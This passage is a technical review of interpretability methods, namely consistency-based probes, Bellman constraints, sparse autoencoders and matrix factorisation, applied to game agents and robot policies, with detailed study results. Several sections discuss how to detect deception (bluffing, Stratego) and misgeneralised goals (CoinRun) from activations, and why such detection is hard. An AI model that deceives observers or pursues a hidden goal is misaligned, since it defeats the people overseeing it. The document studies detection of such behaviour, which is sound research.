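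*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods, including CCS, on harder data. When the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

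Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on computer commands, using training sets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were harmless. None of the methods trained on these examples detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a large model, but only 0.67 on a smaller one. The shortage of positive examples would also affect a search for deceptive states, since most of an agent's behaviour is probably not deceptive. The researchers warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

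The progress since CCS also depends on a pretrained language model, which game networks lack. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this model as a prior, meaning a starting preference for some patterns over others, and calls the pipeline semi-supervised for this reason. A chess network can't read a list of labelled positions and predict the next label, so the score from Wen and colleagues can't be applied to it. Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe that is based on a similar idea but needs only activations. It performed about as well as CCS, and they think both succeed by separating the examples as widely as possible. There is little reason to expect such a probe to avoid picking up the ball's side in Pong.

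### Finding a concept by the shape of its constraints

CCS is one case of a more general proposal. Hänni and colleagues suggest listing the relations that a concept must satisfy and then searching a network for features that satisfy them. The idea comes from defining scientific terms by their role in a theory, so that "electron", for example, means whatever makes the theory's statements about electrons true. Restricting the search to features that the network has learned should exclude most contrived features that also satisfy the relations.

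Hänni offers the following concepts as experiments to try. It is easy to find another feature that satisfies each constraint:

| Concept | Constraint | Another feature that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | A fifty-fifty gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes | The expected number of coins |
| Search over moves | The value now equals the value of the best option | The number of the level |
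| A conserved quantity, such as energy | It stays the same during a rollout but differs between rollouts | The colour of a wall |

Hänni acknowledges that the constraint can't single out utility, since the expected amount of anything satisfies it. For example, an agent's network might predict how many coins the agent will collect even if the agent doesn't want coins.

Several constraints together do better than one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, list rules that any correct evaluation of a chess position must follow. Swapping the two sides' pieces and colours shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move, and neither should playing a forced move. Playing the engine's own recommended move should change it very little. They used these rules to look for mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, with search switched on, but the rules could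 also serve as constraints for a probe. They rule out some of the alternatives to value:

| Feature | Opposite for the two players? | Same after swapping colours? | Same after the best move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am playing White | Yes | No | Yes |
| My lead in material | Yes | Yes | No, it changes during an exchange |
| My expected lead in pawns at the end | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| My expected result | Yes | Yes | Nearly |

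The last two rows show the limit of this approach. Any prediction about the end of the game that is opposite for the two players passes all three tests.

Leela's own evaluation also violates the constraints occasionally. On a scale from −1 to 1, it changed by more than 0.25 after 0.2 per cent of recommended moves and in 0.01 per cent of colour swaps. These violations are rare enough that the constraints should still be useful. But a probe that satisfied the constraints perfectly would be slightly wrong about Leela, because it would miss mistakes that the experimenter wants to detect.

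Constraints can also reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose ten directions satisfy the constraints about equally well. Each could point either way, so there are 20 candidates. Five well-chosen yes-or-no labels could in principle identify the right one, because they distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. The labels would have to come from states where the candidates differ, such as the middle of an exchange. Hänni similarly regards supervised and unsupervised probing as two ends of a scale, with the number of labels or constraints measuring how much information the experimenter has to add.

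### Value in single-player games

A maze or platform game has no opponent whose value is the negative of the agent's. The usual constraint on value in such games is the Bellman equation:

V(t) = average of [r(t) + γV(t + 1)]

V(t) is the value at step t, r(t) is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, explain that only the true value satisfies this equation in every state, but infinitely many wrong answers can satisfy it exactly on a limited set of recordings. For example, suppose every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere, and the only recorded step goes from state A to state B. With γ = 0.9, values of 9 for A and 10 for B fit perfectly, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. In their experiments, networks trained to minimise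 the error in the equation had smaller errors but worse value estimates than networks trained by an iterative method. A linear probe is less flexible than these networks, but it may still have thousands of weights to fit to a few hundred rollouts.

The equation also needs a reward. If the experimenter uses the training reward, the probe will look for the value of what the designers wanted. For the CoinRun agent, that would be how soon the agent will reach the coin, although it was heading for the end of the level. If the experimenter leaves the reward open, the equation rules out nothing, because any function V satisfies it with the reward

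r(t) = V(t) − γV(t + 1)

This is the same freedom that makes potential shaping invisible in behaviour.

In notes that Dumas and colleagues added below their post, Klassert suggests a constraint that doesn't use the reward. The experimenter makes copies of the agent that sometimes act at random, and requires the value of each state to be at least as high under the original policy as under the noisy ones. An agent that pursues a goal competently should satisfy this. But random actions also make side effects less likely. If Bob sometimes acted at random, he would set fire to his garage less often, so the insurance payment and the destruction of Alice's car would both become rarer, and both would satisfy the constraint.

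### Goals and deceptive states

None of these proposals contains a constraint that only a goal satisfies. Hänni's most ambitious suggestion is to search for beliefs and goals together, requiring the agent to choose whatever its beliefs imply is best for its goals. But a goal that is zero everywhere satisfies this trivially, as it does when rewards are inferred from behaviour. Excluding constant goals still leaves all the combinations of goals and planners that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Finding the features inside the network narrows these down only if the network represents its goal as a feature.

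Adding constraints also doesn't separate an agent's own states from its model of someone else's. Farquhar and colleagues argue this about knowledge, because it is useful for a language model to represent what various people believe, and those beliefs can be as logically consistent as its own. Similarly, a game network that represents its opponent's preferences would contain a second set of features that satisfy the constraints on utility.

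To find a deception feature in the one-card bluffing game, an experimenter could require the feature to be high when a bettor bluffs with a hidden weak card and low when the observer can see the same card. A feature that only tracks whether the card is face down would also meet this requirement. The experimenter could instead look for two features, one for what the agent believes and one for what it thinks the observer believes, and mark the states where they disagree. But they would also disagree when the observer hasn't seen the card and the agent has done nothing to mislead anyone. To exclude these cases, the experimenter would have to require that the agent acts in order to cause or maintain the false belief, and no one has a constraint that identifies such an intention from activations alone.

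## Unsupervised features: sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation

An experimenter who can't write down a constraint for goals can instead first split a network's activations into recurring parts, then search for one that behaves like a goal. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and non-negative matrix factorisation do the splitting without labels, but working out what each part means still takes labels of some kind.

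### How the two methods split activations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, which the experimenter trains together on recorded activations. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a standard version. In simplified form, the encoder turns activations h into feature values f, and the decoder rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W h + b), ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ uᵢ

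ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations, and the set of directions is the dictionary. Training chooses the directions, W, b and c to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose h = (3, 4), c = 0 and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild h exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total activity of 7, or as 5 times the third, for a total of 5. The penalty therefore favours the third direction. Many recent SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest feature values.

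Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table H with one row of activations per example and approximates it by a product:

H ≈ A F, with no negative numbers in A or F

Each row of F is a factor, and A gives the strength of each factor in each example. McGrath and colleagues could use this factorisation on AlphaZero because the activations they factorised are never negative. Factors can only add, whereas SAE directions can have negative entries that cancel. There are usually fewer factors than activations, while an SAE dictionary is often several times larger than the layer. The factorisation has no encoder, so each new example requires its own optimisation.

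### Why the split needs an assumption

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that data alone can't identify the independent factors that generated it. Those factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new independent factors that produce exactly the same data. For example, suppose the height and the sideways position of a robot's hand vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Positions along the two diagonals then also vary independently and follow that curve, so the data gives no reason to prefer "height" to "up and to the left" as a factor.

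The extra assumption of sparsity can settle the choice of axes. If usually only one of two quantities is active, typical values are (3, 0) and (0, 3), each with a total activity of 3. Each point's total rises to 3/√2 + 3/√2, or about 4.2, when measured along the diagonals, so training an SAE favours the original axes.

The assumption suits a concept like "the gripper is closing" better than the position of the hand, which always has a value. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes how an SAE covers such a quantity with many features, each active over a short stretch. The paper's alternative gives each feature a block of three numbers instead of one. Editing features at the noun that names the object made a robot policy reach for a different object, with the image and instruction unchanged. This took 2.15 blocks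 on average, compared with 3.5 SAE features. The blocks contain more numbers in total, so their advantage is that related numbers are already grouped.

Training can fail to find the right directions even when the data are sparse. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial activations from known directions. The directions learned by a standard SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 true directions, but only 0.37 when there were about 12,000. Recovery also got worse when some directions appeared much more rarely than others.

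SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each example, which brings the method closer to matrix factorisation. On vision and language models, this raised the agreement between dictionaries by 17.6 per cent over the average of six SAE methods. Ahmed and colleagues found that two standard dictionaries for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83 per cent of the features the researchers could name. The rest depended on the random start, so one training run is weak evidence that a feature exists.

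### Names from people and game records

McGrath and colleagues named AlphaZero's factors by plotting each one's strength on the chessboard and looking for a pattern. Some factors marked squares that pieces could reach along diagonals. Many others had no obvious meaning, even to people who knew chess well.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess and Othello from written lists of moves. They used a program to compute properties of each board, such as which piece stood on a square, and measured how well individual features matched these properties. The features matched far better than those from a network with random weights, but not as well as supervised linear probes.

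Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to find features for plans. Schut and colleagues had looked for a single direction separating AlphaZero's chosen lines from rejected ones. Poupart trained a whole dictionary on better and worse lines from Leela Chess Zero, with features divided into a common group c and a differentiating group d. An extra loss enforces the division:

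extra loss = Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ d⁻|

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse lines. The first term penalises common features that differ between the lines, and the second penalises differentiating features that are active in both.

Poupart named a few features by looking at the boards where they were most active. One seemed to mark the protection of pieces and another a threat by a rook. Poupart hand-picked these examples, and other features responded only to the corner square a1 or to a single line of play. A classifier telling better lines from worse ones had an F1 score of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common features, though Poupart's text gives the opposite order. The SAE reads one square at a time, which makes the task harder, but these scores are little evidence that the features explain Leela's preferences.

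A more recent study uses a simpler agent whose situation the experimenter knows completely. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to put coloured shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket accepts each shape. For example, circles belong in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent has to try a move and see whether the game accepts it.

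The feature names came from the game record. For example, a feature matched "bucket 1" if the agent chose bucket 1 in at least 80 per cent of the decisions where the feature was active. At least one matching feature was active in 78.5 per cent of decisions involving a given shape and in all decisions involving a given bucket. But when any of a bucket's matching features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time, because the false positives of many features add up. The SAE's loss also included a term for predicting the agent's action scores, which made buckets easier to find because the bucket is the agent's next output.

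One feature was most active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. The researchers interpret this move as trying out one of the two rules. The label "circle into bucket 1 at the start" fits the same examples and includes no claim about the agent's purpose.

### Names for what a robot is doing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, using activations averaged over all tokens at each step. People then named features by watching robot recordings for events that coincided with each feature's activity, and found a recognisable pattern for 95 of 120 randomly chosen features.

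Many of these patterns were specific to one scene. The researchers labelled 30 features from each of two datasets as general or memorised, and trained a classifier on statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature was active. For π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the classifier marked 97 per cent of features as memorised. The figure was 89 per cent for π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings, and 99.5 per cent for OpenVLA.

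Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on averaging the tokens and on naming features by eye. They trained their SAEs on each token separately and wrote a list of concepts in advance, including states ("the bowl is grasped") and decisions ("the gripper closes next"). They then used simulator labels to match features to concepts. A feature was named after a concept if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the time the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept was true. The name also had to pass on new episodes.

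They applied the same rule to single activations and to random directions. The table gives the number of concepts that each could name:

| Robot policy and task | SAE features | Single activations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid | 14 | 0 | 0 |
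| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The real-robot counts are for the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, and the labels come from sensors and object tracking. In the bell task, the rule matched random directions to 12 concepts, so a precise match on new episodes is not enough to show that training the SAE found anything special. The rule found no matches when the labels were shuffled.

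These results conflict with those of Swann and colleagues less than they might seem to, because a dictionary with thousands of memorised features can still contain a few dozen that match concepts on a list. The 5 per cent minimum is also low, since a feature can be named "gripper closes next" even if it is inactive for 95 per cent of closures. Supervised linear probes did better on the real robot, reading every concept on the list with a median AUROC of at least 0.99. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

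### Features tied to movements

A list of concepts limits the names to things somebody has thought of. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies events from the robot's movements. A program reduces the path of the robot's hand to points joined by straight lines, keeping only as many points as it needs to stay close to the real path. It then groups the points by similarity in camera images, arm state and task progress. These groups typically correspond to events such as a grasp or a release.

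The researchers ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at these events. A vision-language model wrote captions for OpenVLA's events, but the captions didn't affect the ranking or establish what a feature means. To test the ranking, they set one top feature at a time to zero and measured how often the robot succeeded:

| Part of the network | No change | Features that change at events | Features most active overall | Random features |
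|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, images and text, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action generation, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

For OpenVLA, the events evidently picked out features that matter. In the action-generating part of π0.5, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working, so using events to pick features added nothing. The method also misses anything that doesn't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping or the robot switching its attention to another object, and it would miss a change of goal until the arm moved differently.

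### Changing a feature during a rollout

Swann and colleagues tested two of their feature names by increasing those features while π0.5 was running. One feature was active when the gripper hovered above an object before a grasp, and increasing it made the robot hover there without picking anything up. The other was active while the robot carried an object. Increasing it made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the destination. These effects fit the names, but the researchers tried each feature on only three tasks, and many other features with clear patterns had weak or unpredictable effects.

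Ahmed and colleagues ran a larger test on OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 movements, holding one feature at a high value raised the share of steps in the expected direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. A direction fitted with labels did about as well, and random directions had almost no effect. On π0.5, the robot moved along the expected axis but in the wrong direction. Increasing the feature for "moving forwards along the x axis" cut the share of forward steps from 36 to 6 per cent. Directions from supervised probes pointed the wrong way too. A feature can therefore predict an action reliably even when increasing it causes the opposite action.

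Removing a single feature may also do nothing. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs and found features for a concept by comparing tasks that involve it with tasks that don't. Removing one such feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. This is probably because several features carry the same information.

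Grant and colleagues also found a problem with naming features from recordings alone. They recorded a real robot's activations while it handled an object, moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and replayed the activations in the part of the network that generates actions. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, though without the replay it went to the object. Someone who watches only the original recordings might label a feature "reaching for the block" when it represents "reaching for this spot on the table", because the block was always at that spot.

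### Features that predict and explain failure

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used the outcomes of rollouts to choose which features to name. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6 per cent of runs. For each feature, they counted the successes among the 30 runs in which it was most active. For feature 480, only one of the 30 runs succeeded. A vision-language model then watched clips in which the feature's activity rose and described the robot's behaviour, for example an arm moving towards a pot's handle without holding the pot.

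The researchers tested how well each description predicted its feature's activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, so a description that plausibly fits a few clips can still be wrong.

The features predicted failure about as well as the original activations, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80. Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulator from saved states to estimate when a run became impossible to rescue. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the features and 0.65 for the activations, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

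These scores may reflect the robot's state less than they appear to. The activations came from the first layer and were averaged over the image, so they should still be close to the camera input. OpenVLA also succeeded in 80 per cent of runs on one task and 12 per cent on another, which had two moka pots, so a feature that only detects moka pots would predict failure quite well. Feature 480's failures came from four tasks, so it isn't just a detector for one of them. Still, a baseline that predicts from the task alone would be a fairer comparison than the paper's baseline, which always predicts the more common outcome.

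Ahmed and colleagues built an alarm from their named features. On π0.5 in simulation, it had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for an alarm using all the activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. Because the alarm adds up a contribution from each feature, its output can also be used to see which concepts set it off. For instance, the feature for closing the gripper might have been active before the one for being near the bowl. A language model turned this information into explanations, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, because the list of concepts was too short to explain what had gone wrong.

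### How many labels a dictionary saves

With a good dictionary, one can pick a direction from a list instead of fitting one, which can take far fewer labels. Suppose a concept is true in 10 per cent of moments and the dictionary has 16,384 features, as in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on OpenVLA. If an unrelated feature is active in k labelled moments, the probability that the concept is true in all of them is 0.1ᵏ. With k = 3, about 16 unrelated features would match the concept by chance. With k = 6, the expected number is below 0.02, provided that the moments come from separate episodes.

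The number of labels then depends on how much of the concept the right feature covers:

| Share of the concept's cases where the feature is active | Positive cases needed for six activations | Labelled moments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 120 |
| 5% | 120 | 1,200 |

A linear probe on the same layer has 4,096 weights to fit, so needing only 120 labels would be a real reduction, but 1,200 might be enough for the probe as well. If the concept has no feature of its own, the dictionary doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. None of these robot studies measured the reduction. Ahmed and colleagues labelled every frame, which takes no extra effort in a simulator.

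The clearer benefit of unsupervised features is that nobody has to choose the concept in advance. Swann and colleagues found a feature that was most active when a robot grasped chess pieces in one particular office, a concept hardly anyone would have thought to label. A person can inspect each feature in a few minutes, but there are thousands of them, and the person may name a feature incorrectly.

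### Whether anyone would recognise a goal or a deception

An SAE could easily miss a goal that never changes, because its decoder adds the same constant c to every reconstruction. If an agent always looks for cheese, any activations that represent this goal may be the same in every example, and c can reproduce them without a feature. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 88 to 95 per cent of the length of π0.5's activation vectors came from an offset shared by all of them, and they subtracted it before training the SAE. There is no evidence that this offset contained a goal, but subtracting it would have removed any constant goal.

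Training one dictionary on agents with different preferences, like those of Brown and Young, would avoid this. The experimenter could then label each agent once, rather than labelling every moment, and look for a feature that separates the agents in identical scenes.

Even if a feature represents the agent's goal, its name may be wrong. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the end of the level, so a feature for "heading for the end of the level" would be active in clips where the agent runs towards the coin. A person would probably name it "going for the coin", and a rule based on simulator labels could make the same mistake. The mistake would show only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

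A deception feature is likely to be harder to find. If misleading acts are rare, a feature for them improves the average reconstruction very little, so the SAE may not learn one. Ahmed and colleagues' rule also requires a feature to have at least 50 activations spread over at least five episodes. A feature that met this rule would be named "deception" only if someone had put deception on the list and could label it. Even then, the feature might only combine facts about the game with the agent's action, like the bluff probe in the one-card game.

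In Stratego, a person watching the clips for such a feature would see one piece chasing another. They would suspect a bluff only if they knew the hidden ranks and what the opponent had already seen. They could then check whether the feature's activity falls when the opponent knows the chasing piece's rank. The dictionary would have provided a candidate to test, but the test still relies on someone's definition of deception.
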